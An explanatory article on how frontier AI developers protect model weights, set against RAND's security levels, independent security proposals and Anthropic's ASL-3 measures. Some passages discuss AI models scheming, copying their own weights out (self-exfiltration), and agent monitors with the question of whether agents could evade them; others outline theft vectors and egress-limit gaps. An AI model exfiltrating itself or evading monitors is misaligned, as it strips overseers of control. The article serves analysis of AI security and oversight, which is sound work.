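# How well frontier AI developers protect their model weights, compared with recommended security levels

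## Model weights and the five RAND security levels

After training, a large AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text or images well, and they hold nearly everything that the training run produced. Anyone who copies the file has a working model without the filters, logs and account bans that the developer applies to its own service. The developer cannot recall the copy, as Meta learned when its Llama model leaked in 2023 and the French company Mistral learned when one of its models leaked in early 2024. Copying data out of the systems meant to hold it is called exfiltration. Weight exfiltration mainly concerns frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the limit of current capability.

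The best-known scale for comparing how well these companies guard their weights comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) sorts attackers into five classes and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5.

### What a thief needs

Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival reproducing either would also need the data and the research behind the training methods. A thief who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and the architecture, which is the layout of the network into which the weights fit. They put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word),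 and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the file.

Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Much training data comes from the public web. Weights are stored on servers, and most people who use a model never need to read them because they only send text and get text back. A developer can therefore let its staff use a model through an interface that doesn't give them direct access to the weights.

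The size of model weights also helps the defender. Frontier models already took up terabytes in 2024, and a thief has to move that data over a connection where the defender can watch for the transfer or slow it down. In one of RAND's examples, a server sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years.

The real margin is smaller, because a thief could keep only four bits of each weight and still have a model that performs decently. Many models also send each token through only some of their sub-networks, so a quarter of the file might already be dangerous. The paper advises developers to set limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than the file, which still leaves a margin of about 28 years in this example. It concedes that the approach might stop working if much smaller models gained dangerous capabilities.

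### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (the report's concluding chapter says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more had previously worked at such organisations. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six people from the security industry and two experts on insiders, meaning people who misuse their legitimate access, either on their own initiative or because someone else induces them to. More than half the panel therefore worked, or had worked, in the industry that the scale is now used to judge, which probably made the advice more practical and perhaps a little more lenient.

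The authors drew on the interviews and published cases to compile 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Some are common, such as tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting outdated software. Others include bribery, tampering with a supplier's product, armed break-ins, and reading secrets from a chip's power consumption. The authors included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret.

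The experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. They reviewed draft scores, raised objections, and debated them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The published scores are rounded and reflect the centre of expert opinion, not an arithmetic mean. They exclude any judgement that an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers that had already carried it out.

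### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines five classes of attacker, the operational capacities OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and skill | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
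| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to sensitive systems |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, from hackers to human-intelligence officers | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
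| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled researchers, who have far less money and skill than a syndicate but far better access. Nevo and colleagues group them because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

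The distinction between OC4 and OC5 is the most important one for frontier developers. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A developer whose models interest such a state should therefore treat OC4 operations as a routine threat. It would face an OC5 operation only if the state ranked stealing the developer's weights among its highest priorities.

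The common practice of rating a system's security by what a break-in would cost overstates the obstacle for a state that already owns a stock of software flaws. A flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, but such a state pays much less for each further use of a flaw, as the RAND report points out.

### One attack, scored from OC1 to OC5

Candidate placement shows how the scoring works. A state trains an agent, helps them become a strong applicant and gets them hired into a sensitive job. Because employers select on similar criteria, the state doesn't have to train agents for a particular company and can use people it trained long before it chose the target. RAND's historical examples include Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, who passed the country's chemical and biological weapons research to the Soviet Union.

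Amateurs, opportunists and crime syndicates each score 1 for candidate placement, which means a chance of success of up to 20 percent. A standard state operation scores 3 (40 to 60 percent), and a top-priority state operation scores 5 (more than 80 percent). For bribery, the scores in the same order are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. A syndicate can pay or persuade someone who already works at the company, but it rarely has the patience to get its own agent hired there.

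RAND used these scores to set the security levels, assigning each countermeasure to the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 on the attack it addresses. Bribery first scores above 1 at OC3, so a programme against insiders starts at SL3. Candidate placement first does so at OC4, so SL4 adds vetting modelled on the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons. In the printed table, nine of the 38 vectors follow the same pattern as candidate placement, scoring 1 up to OC3 and higher from OC4, although the accompanying text gives the number as eight.

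The scores are for an average technology company with SL1 protection, so they are of little use for estimating the odds against a frontier developer that has done more. An attack counts as a success if it only brings the thief closer to the weights. Each score also covers a single attempt. If one placement has an even chance of working, the chance that at least one of three independent placements works is $1 - 0.5^3$, or 87.5 percent. The cut-off is fairly generous to the defender, since a level does not have to cover an attack with a 20 percent chance of success.

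### What each level adds

A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic professionals. At SL3, a system can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders, and at SL4, most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. RAND is more cautious about SL5, writing only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop the majority of attacks that the most capable states treat as a top priority.

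RAND (2024) sets a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures it thinks are needed to reach that level. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table shows the main additions at each level, taken from the detailed lists in the report's appendix.

| Level | Access control | Hardware and isolation | Personnel | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Access for relevant groups of staff only; a log of who opened the weights | Ordinary cloud data centres; encryption of the weights | Security training for new staff | Internal review at least once a year |
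| SL2 | Physical security keys for login; weights on servers only, never on laptops | Separate networks for staff and guests; stronger encryption | Regular training; fake phishing emails; a response team on call day and night | Outside penetration test; rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | No direct reading of the weights; caps on the number of people with access; approval by two people for changes to sensitive code | Machines shared with no other organisation; routine sweeps for planted devices | Background checks; six-monthly screening of people with access; at least two dozen security staff, or 5 percent of headcount if that is more | Elite outside team with source code and employee credentials; two independent layers of defence |
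| SL4 | A delay of at least 24 hours on changes to the code around the weights; no physical entry for one or two people alone | Physically separate storage; bandwidth limits in the hardware; special-purpose chips at every connection | About 100 security staff, ten or more with experience of state hackers; vetting of investors | Deliberate attempts to smuggle the weights out; four independent layers |
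| SL5 | No unaccompanied work by anyone; no recovery of lost keys | A completely isolated network or tamperproof modules; armed guards | Physical protection for executives and staff with access | A dedicated team that hunts for unknown flaws; eight independent layers |

RAND defines an independent layer as a defence that should hold even if every other one has failed. Testers attack each layer separately and count the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. The number of layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again from SL4 to SL5 because state attackers hold stocks of zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, so a defender has to assume that several layers are already broken.

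SL1 is close to what a company gets by renting servers from a large cloud provider and turning on the standard protections. SL2 is good industry practice applied everywhere, but it doesn't address insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues call one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

The first large change in how people work comes at SL3. Even authorised staff may no longer read the weights directly, and the benchmark offers three ways to let them work anyway:

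- Staff use functions that the security team has checked, for instance one that takes in text and returns only the model's answer. The checking is subtle work. A function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but an engineer can call it until the whole file is out.
- Staff run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can leave. This is an egress limit, and RAND suggests less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year as an example.
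- Staff work freely with the weights on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

RAND caps the second kind of access at 100 people and the third at 50, and lets no more than 20 people make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. This is a strict form of two-party control, the rule that no one can reach the weights without a second person's consent. These limits make work harder for researchers, because much popular software for debugging models or studying their internals needs full access to the weights and so fails the benchmark.

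RAND's sample numbers for the egress limit are not quite consistent. Besides the 1 percent, the appendix suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher and gives 50 accounts as an example. Someone who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model. With the tenfold discount that RAND recommends, they would have the useful part in two months. A developer could therefore adopt these figures and still be exposed to an attacker who had taken over many accounts.

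At SL4, the developer no longer relies on software where its failure would expose the weights. Hardware limits output instead, such as a cable that physically can't carry much data, because an attacker could rewrite a program that sets the limit. The limit now covers every connection between the weights and the outside world, at perhaps 5 percent of the weights' size per year.

The SL4 benchmark also includes confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a sealed region of the chip. The key never leaves that region, and only code that auditors have approved may run there. The benchmark requires protection against someone with physical access to the machine, which the versions of this technique for AI chips did not provide in 2024. RAND also suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the storage rules, and expected popular machine-learning software to fail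 a strict security review because it depends on so much outside code. At SL4 the security team can also veto decisions about products and networks, and the company puts preventing leaks ahead of speed.

SL5 allows the weights to be kept in two places. One is a network with no outside connection, from which at most 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month, after several people have reviewed each transfer. That suits training and some research, but not serving customers. For commercial use, RAND proposed a new kind of sealed device, like the modules that protect the master keys of internet encryption. It would answer queries and allow some further training, but would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no existing implementation and left basic design questions open, such as how to copy weights from one device to another when demand rises.

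### Limits of the scale

Nevo and colleagues call their benchmarks preliminary and write that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". No body certifies that a developer has reached a level. A company or critic that places a developer at SL3 is making a judgement, usually after seeing only part of the evidence. RAND researchers later studied how sectors such as nuclear power and health care enforce security standards. They found that it was essential, among other things, to have ways to verify and enforce compliance, and the 2024 scale has neither.

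The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed only about the details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker to the view that nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They were just as divided on egress limits, which some considered very effective with few drawbacks and others considered ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work. The benchmarks are therefore weakest as evidence at the levels meant for state attackers. A developer with every SL4 measure in place would be following a middle reading of expert opinion, but some of the experts would still not expect its security to hold.

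A developer's security level also depends on its weakest protection. Strong security around the main copy of the weights does not matter if an attacker can steal a poorly protected second copy from a forgotten server. Heavy spending on defenses against hackers does not stop a bribed employee. Outsiders cannot infer a level from seeing one strong measure, or even ten. Evidence of a serious gap is more informative, because one gap can be enough to rule a level out.

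The scores may understate the danger. Government experts told the authors that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew about had never become public, so a list based on publicly known cases will miss some methods. The authors also assumed that the hostile state is foreign. A developer whose own government is willing to act against companies on its soil has a much harder task. The scores also date from 2024, and the authors marked several attacks as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering and all five that are specific to AI.

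The scale does not apply to models whose weights the developer has deliberately released, since guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another. It also does not cover misuse of a model through its normal public interface. Nor does it cover algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how behind a model, which a thief can take without touching the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a parallel scale for those insights. RAND left developers and governments to decide which models need which level.

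### What was within reach in 2024

Nevo and colleagues drew up a list of eight urgent measures for frontier developers and judged most of them feasible within about a year:

- a security plan centred on theft of the weights
- fewer places where copies of the weights exist
- fewer people with access
- interfaces that resist copying
- programmes against insider threats
- several layers of defence
- realistic attacks by outside testers
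- confidential computing, which they thought harder than the rest

The RAND report said that frontier developers had not yet put these measures fully in place, but it named no company. Much of the list comes from the SL3 benchmark, and the researchers had spoken to fourteen senior people at such companies, so it is reasonable to infer that the industry as a whole had not reached SL3 in mid-2024.

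RAND's 2024 report stated that SL5, the top level, was "currently not possible" to achieve, and that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. A developer would probably need help from the national security community to put every measure in place. The missing measures might take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and deploy, which points to about 2029. The five-year figure is only an example, with no calculation behind it, and it assumes that someone starts the work. RAND doubted that developers would do so unprompted, and urged early work on physical limits on bandwidth, sealed hardware for running models, and isolated networks for training and research. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out detailed requirements in 2026.

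## The security level that independent plans required before AI automates AI research

RAND did not specify which models need which security level. Around the start of 2025, AI safety researchers outside the large developers proposed levels for one case, an AI that can do most or all of the work of a developer's own researchers and engineers. Their proposals ranged from roughly SL4, which should stop the standard operations of leading state hackers, to SL5. Nobody has to follow these proposals, but they are useful for comparison because they were intended as minimums.

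### Hobbhahn's demand for SL4

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) imagined a developer that expects to build such an AI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but he was giving his personal opinion. He thought catastrophe would be the default unless this developer achieved at least two things. One is that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming, which means hiding its own goals while appearing to cooperate. The other is that the weights are at SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher.

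Besides securing the weights, he said the developer should protect its algorithmic secrets, which he expected to need somewhat different measures, and stop malicious actors from doing large fine-tuning runs on its machines. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a model behaves. Someone who can do it in secret gets a version of the model without safeguards and doesn't have to move the weights off those machines.

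Hobbhahn's case for security goes roughly like this:

1. The first AI that can replace top researchers is also the best tool anyone will have for safety research. He imagined it compressing 100 years of human safety research into less than a year.
2. Nobody will be able to prove by then that such an AI is trustworthy. He assumed no major breakthroughs in alignment, so the developer has to monitor what the model writes and does, and restrict what it can reach.
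3. The monitoring and the restrictions run on the developer's systems. A copy of the model somewhere else runs without them.
4. A thief could make that copy, or the model could make it by self-exfiltration, copying its own weights out of the developer's control. Either way, the developer can no longer ensure that anyone uses the safety methods it has worked out.

Theft is a problem even if the second step is too pessimistic. A trustworthy model would presumably not copy itself out, but a thief can retrain it to be untrustworthy. So, unlike the argument about self-exfiltration, the argument for keeping thieves out doesn't depend on whether AI systems will scheme.

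Hobbhahn doubted that anyone could go much further than SL4 in time. He thought it "likely impossible" to implement all of RAND's SL5 recommendations within two or three years, and expected developers to have to choose among them. Some of the measures might take years to develop but not seem urgent today, so they will exist only if a developer starts early. He also wanted security teams to get new models about three months before the public, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their defences. He compared the plan to giving a car brakes before anyone has thought about seatbelts or airbags, and said that the post was low-effort and that he was not a security expert.

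### Two thresholds from a workshop

A few months later, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presented proposals from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. Its authors came from Western institutions such as Redwood Research and Mila and Chinese ones such as Fudan and Tsinghua universities, so the paper carries some weight as a consensus across countries that compete in AI.

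They replaced the idea of an AI researcher with two thresholds. A developer reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. It has crossed this threshold if losing the agents in its software research would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. By then, it should understand in detail how it trains and tests its systems, and it should have tools that catch agents misusing its computers. Those tools have to work against agents that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

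Threshold Two concerns how fast AI can become dangerous. AI agents reach it when they can improve themselves or other systems under four conditions:

- They get there quickly, for example within a year.
- They reach catastrophic capabilities, meaning enough to disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths.
- They need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training at the time.
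- They need no more human help than a handful of people with generic technical skills.

The full security demand applies from this second point. By then, developers should be able to stop AI systems from exfiltrating their own software and defend that software against "highly well-resourced cyberattacks and insider threats". Clymer and colleagues cite RAND's report but don't pick a level. The lowest reasonable reading of their demand is SL4, because SL3 doesn't cover state hackers. They add that stopping the most capable attacks would take years of work and measures far beyond what leading developers do now, which sounds closer to SL5.

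They argue, more explicitly than Hobbhahn, that a model past Threshold Two can keep improving after it leaks, even if the thief has no talented workforce. A model stolen today would improve little over the next year unless the thief had good researchers. A model past the threshold that escaped by itself might become extremely dangerous only after months or years.

The paper acknowledges that spreading powerful models could also strengthen defences against misuse and keep power from concentrating in a few hands, and the researchers weren't sure how attack and defence would balance out. They still judged that caution was warranted until society had shown it could withstand catastrophic attacks. They also allowed that nobody may ever cross Threshold Two, because rapid improvement through software alone may not happen.

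Their remark on timing probably matters most for developers. Most of the safety practices they recommend need more than two years of preparation, so a developer that started all of them in April 2025 would finish after April 2027.

### Why some researchers asked for SL5

Other AI safety researchers thought SL4 was too weak. In online discussions from the same period, some argued for SL5 once AI makes AI research ten times faster, followed quickly by equally strong protection for algorithmic secrets and against unauthorised use inside the company. They took SL5 to mean an 80 to 90 percent chance of keeping the weights from China for two years, even if China made stealing them one of its top few hacking operations of the year.

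Asher Brass told Hobbhahn that if companies only reach SL4, the most capable states will probably steal the weights whenever they make it a top priority. This follows almost directly from RAND's definitions, and it is a problem for Hobbhahn's plan, which relies on one or a few American projects keeping their lead long enough to do the safety research. A rival state would make it a top priority to steal an AI that can replace top researchers, so SL4 seems inadequate in the situation the plan was written for.

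Brass agreed that companies almost certainly couldn't reach SL5 alone in two or three years, and concluded that a plan has to account for this. Governments could invest heavily in the companies' security, or rival states could join an international project. Otherwise, the plan has to still work if the weights are stolen. Brass also wanted developers to protect their training data, since someone who can poison the data may do more harm than someone who steals the finished model.

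SL5 costs revenue because a company can't serve customers from an isolated network. This matters less in Hobbhahn's scenario, because the most advanced models aren't available to the public anyway and spend most of their time on safety research. But that scenario requires the developer to give up the income from its best model when the model is most valuable.

### Objections to the demands

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected to the claim that missing any part of the minimum would very likely end in catastrophe. He thought it wasn't crazy to imagine a good outcome without SL4, even if only by luck. Hobbhahn largely conceded this and replied that he should have described the risk as clearly higher than humanity ought to accept, which can be true even if catastrophe is far from certain. The need for SL4 therefore depends on how much risk is acceptable, and someone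 who tolerates more risk, or thinks theft is less likely, could reasonably settle for less security. Shah still thought the recommended actions might well be worth taking because they reduce risk.

One participant in the discussions about SL5, who had worked in formal security, made a more radical objection, which was that no known measures could protect a file in daily use from a determined state for two years. The critic also thought that RAND had left out a whole set of standard spying techniques, and that companies would never accept the isolation and supplier controls, but would put in something much weaker and call it equivalent. Part of the dispute was over the phrase "top priority", which the critic first took to mean one of a state's three most important goals overall, on a par with its own survival. The other side explained that it meant one of the state's top few hacking operations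 of the year. The critic still thought two years of protection was unrealistic, and preferred to plan for what happens after a theft.

In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed a year later. People can evidently write detailed requirements for SL5, which answers the weaker form of the objection. Only real attacks, or very good simulated ones, can show whether a system built to those requirements would stay secure for two years.

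Another commenter on Hobbhahn's post doubted how much protecting weights would achieve. The Chinese company DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 model roughly nine weeks after its release, probably without stealing anything. If rivals catch up that fast by themselves, protecting the weights preserves only a nine-week lead. This is a good objection as long as research moves at human speed. If AI made research ten times faster, though, a nine-week lead would equal about 90 weeks of progress at the old pace, and a thief could erase it in a day. The objection does show why both Hobbhahn and the supporters of SL5 also want to protect algorithmic secrets, which one employee can leak far more easily than terabytes of weights.

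The last difficulty is that the five classes of attacker in RAND's scale are all people and organisations. As another commenter complained, the RAND report doesn't cover a model that becomes the attacker, so a developer could meet the SL4 benchmark without checking whether its own agents could copy the weights out. Some of RAND's measures would still help, since an egress limit slows down any copying. But an AI agent that does research already has legitimate access to many of the company's systems, and there may be thousands of copies of it. Clymer and colleagues list AI systems separately among the attackers, which seems the better way to write the requirement.

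### Writing the code and replacing the researcher

In late 2026, some of these triggers are nearer than others. The easiest figure to find is the share of code that AI writes. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* put Anthropic's share at 80 percent. The Decoder has since reported a share of over 90 percent, with people still directing the work.

That is a long way from replacing a top researcher. Researchers also decide which experiments to run, interpret results and review each other's work. Suppose that coding takes up a share $c$ of their time and that AI makes it instant, while everything else takes as long as before. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

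$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

With half the time spent on coding, the factor is 2. It reaches 10 only if coding took up 90 percent of the time.

Thomas Kwa, of the AI evaluation group METR, used a similar model to argue that a large rise in code output doesn't mean an equally large gain in research. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, code output couldn't rise beyond a fixed multiple. So when it rises further, some of the extra code is probably worth less than what engineers wrote before. Engineers may be testing many more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. The formula is only a rough guide, because others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and real teams can shift their time towards whatever AI does well.

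One of Anthropic's internal experiments comes closer to measuring what makes a top researcher. The company took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reported that Claude matched the human's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, a fast rise for five months. Still, choosing one good step is much easier than running a six-month project, where a researcher also has to notice if the question is wrong.

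In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure the whole range of this work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each task on a six-step scale that runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI.

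By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent. Anthropic found no work that Claude did fully autonomously. This suggests that Hobbhahn's trigger had not been met, since an AI that could replace a top researcher without loss should be able to do at least some kinds of research with nobody involved.

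Claude models rated Claude's work for the index, so bias in those ratings could make the 26 percent figure too high or too low. That bias would have to change a great deal between February and August to explain the growth, so the trend is probably more reliable than the figure itself.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The other triggers are about speed, which METR has estimated at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. About 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is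 Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and they guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

The central estimate rests largely on scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, those scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warned that benchmarks may not reflect how much of the real work AI has taken over. METR did have better evidence than benchmarks, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore can't check much of the evidence for the conclusion.

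It takes one more step to compare a factor of 2 with the tenfold speed-up at which some researchers wanted SL5. "Ten times faster" can mean that progress itself is ten times faster, or only that the staff are. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, estimated that AI as useful as making every employee ten times faster would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. Suppose that progress speeds up by $s^a$ when staff become $s$ times faster. AI Lab Watch's figures then give

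$$10^a = 3, \qquad a \approx 0.48$$

and a doubling of progress corresponds to staff who are about four times faster. METR's upper figure of 3 would correspond to exactly ten. On this very rough conversion, Anthropic is probably still short of the tenfold mark if it refers to staff, but within the range of METR's uncertainty. If it refers to progress itself, Anthropic is clearly short of it.

Threshold One looks closer, and Anthropic may well have crossed it. On METR's central figures, removing AI's share of the acceleration would slow progress from 2 times the old pace to about 1.2 times, a loss of 40 percent. By the formula above, laying off half the staff would reduce progress by about 28 percent. The threshold is crossed when losing the agents would slow progress more than losing half the staff, so Anthropic would be past it on these figures. With METR's low figure of 1.3, losing AI would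 reduce progress by only 18 percent, and Anthropic would not have crossed it. The calculation probably understates AI's role, though, because engineers were already using AI during METR's baseline period.

Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to have tools against misbehaving agents by this stage, and Anthropic has some. In August 2026, an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent actions before they happened. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review around 50 of them. These figures confirm that the monitoring exists at scale, but they don't include an estimate of how much misuse it misses. Clymer and colleagues asked for tools that work against an agent trying to evade them, and the figures don't show whether Anthropic's tools do.

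There is no comparable public sign that AI has reached Threshold Two. That threshold requires AI that can improve itself to catastrophic capabilities with help from only a few people of ordinary skill. But Anthropic's staff still take part in all the research the company measured.

### What Anthropic has said about its own threshold

Anthropic has its own threshold for automated research, and its public statements have been more confident than its private ones. In the published version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was less certain in the unpublished version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure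 exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic's case therefore seems to have gone from weak in the spring to borderline by the summer.

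All of this concerns only Anthropic; OpenAI and Google DeepMind could be ahead of it or behind it, and outsiders have little evidence to judge by. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A developer could therefore cross one of these thresholds months before anyone outside the company knew.

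Little time remains compared with how long preparation takes. Hobbhahn's guess for an AI that replaces a top researcher was 2027. The Next Web reported from METR's data that the length of tasks AI can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. At the faster rate, it grows about eightfold in a year. The SL5 Task Force's target falls in 2028. AI Lab Watch noted that a promise to reach a security level when the time comes doesn't help much, because a company that reaches the threshold may not have the matching security ready.

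## Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures of May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it also activated a stricter set of protections, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. The standard belongs to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that dates from 2023. One part of the standard deals with users who try to get dangerous help from the model, and the other, the ASL-3 Security Standard, deals with people who try to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company implemented both parts, with enough detail on security to allow a comparison with RAND's SL3. ASL-3 aims for roughly the same protection as SL3 against outside criminals, but clearly less against insiders.

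### Why Anthropic acted before it had to

The RSP requires stronger protection for models that reach certain capability thresholds. The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The policy required ASL-3 because Anthropic could not rule out this ability, although it had not established that the model had it.

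Claude Opus 4 clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some test tasks related to such weapons. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tried. After launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to apply the new protections to its next most advanced model, whether or not that model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before a model required them, and it expected to need practice in running them. It also kept the option of returning to the baseline, ASL-2, if further tests showed that the model did not need the new protections.

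ASL-3 security was therefore designed mainly with small groups of terrorists in mind. But the same standard was supposed to cover automated AI research too, at least at first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required ASL-3 security for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Protection against theft by states, under a future ASL-4 standard, became compulsory only at the next threshold, which was two years of average AI progress within one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The threshold was therefore a one-year growth of about

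$$35^2 \approx 1{,}000$$

Hobbhahn's trigger for SL4, an AI that can replace a top researcher, falls between these two thresholds or close to the upper one. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could have used defences designed to stop criminals to protect a model that did all the work of its junior researchers. One outside critic argued that such a model could already speed up AI research considerably, and that ASL-3 would have to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold. This seems right, since a security standard has to be strong enough for the most capable model it covers.

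### The attackers in scope and those left out

The standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers politically motivated hackers, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees (with a large exception) and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

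Anthropic left out four groups:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example with a new combination of attacks or through a compromised insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, a term that the policy defines by access
- insiders whom a state has compromised

The ASL-3 measures are thus meant to stop some attacks by state hackers, such as a malicious email sent to thousands of companies. Attacks in which a state specifically targets Anthropic are out of scope, so ASL-3 isn't meant to provide the protection that SL4 is for.

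Anthropic reasoned that the model would not make these attackers meaningfully more dangerous, and expected further testing to confirm this. The argument is fair for weapons, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can bring a biology graduate up to speed. It is much weaker for a model that automates research, which a state with an AI programme would have plenty of use for.

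### The change of 14 May

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or state-compromised. Until then, the only insiders the policy had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

A footnote defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. They have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or can request it for a limited time. Basic insiders have no access to these systems. The standard therefore covers employees who would have to break in, but excludes those who already have access or can request it.

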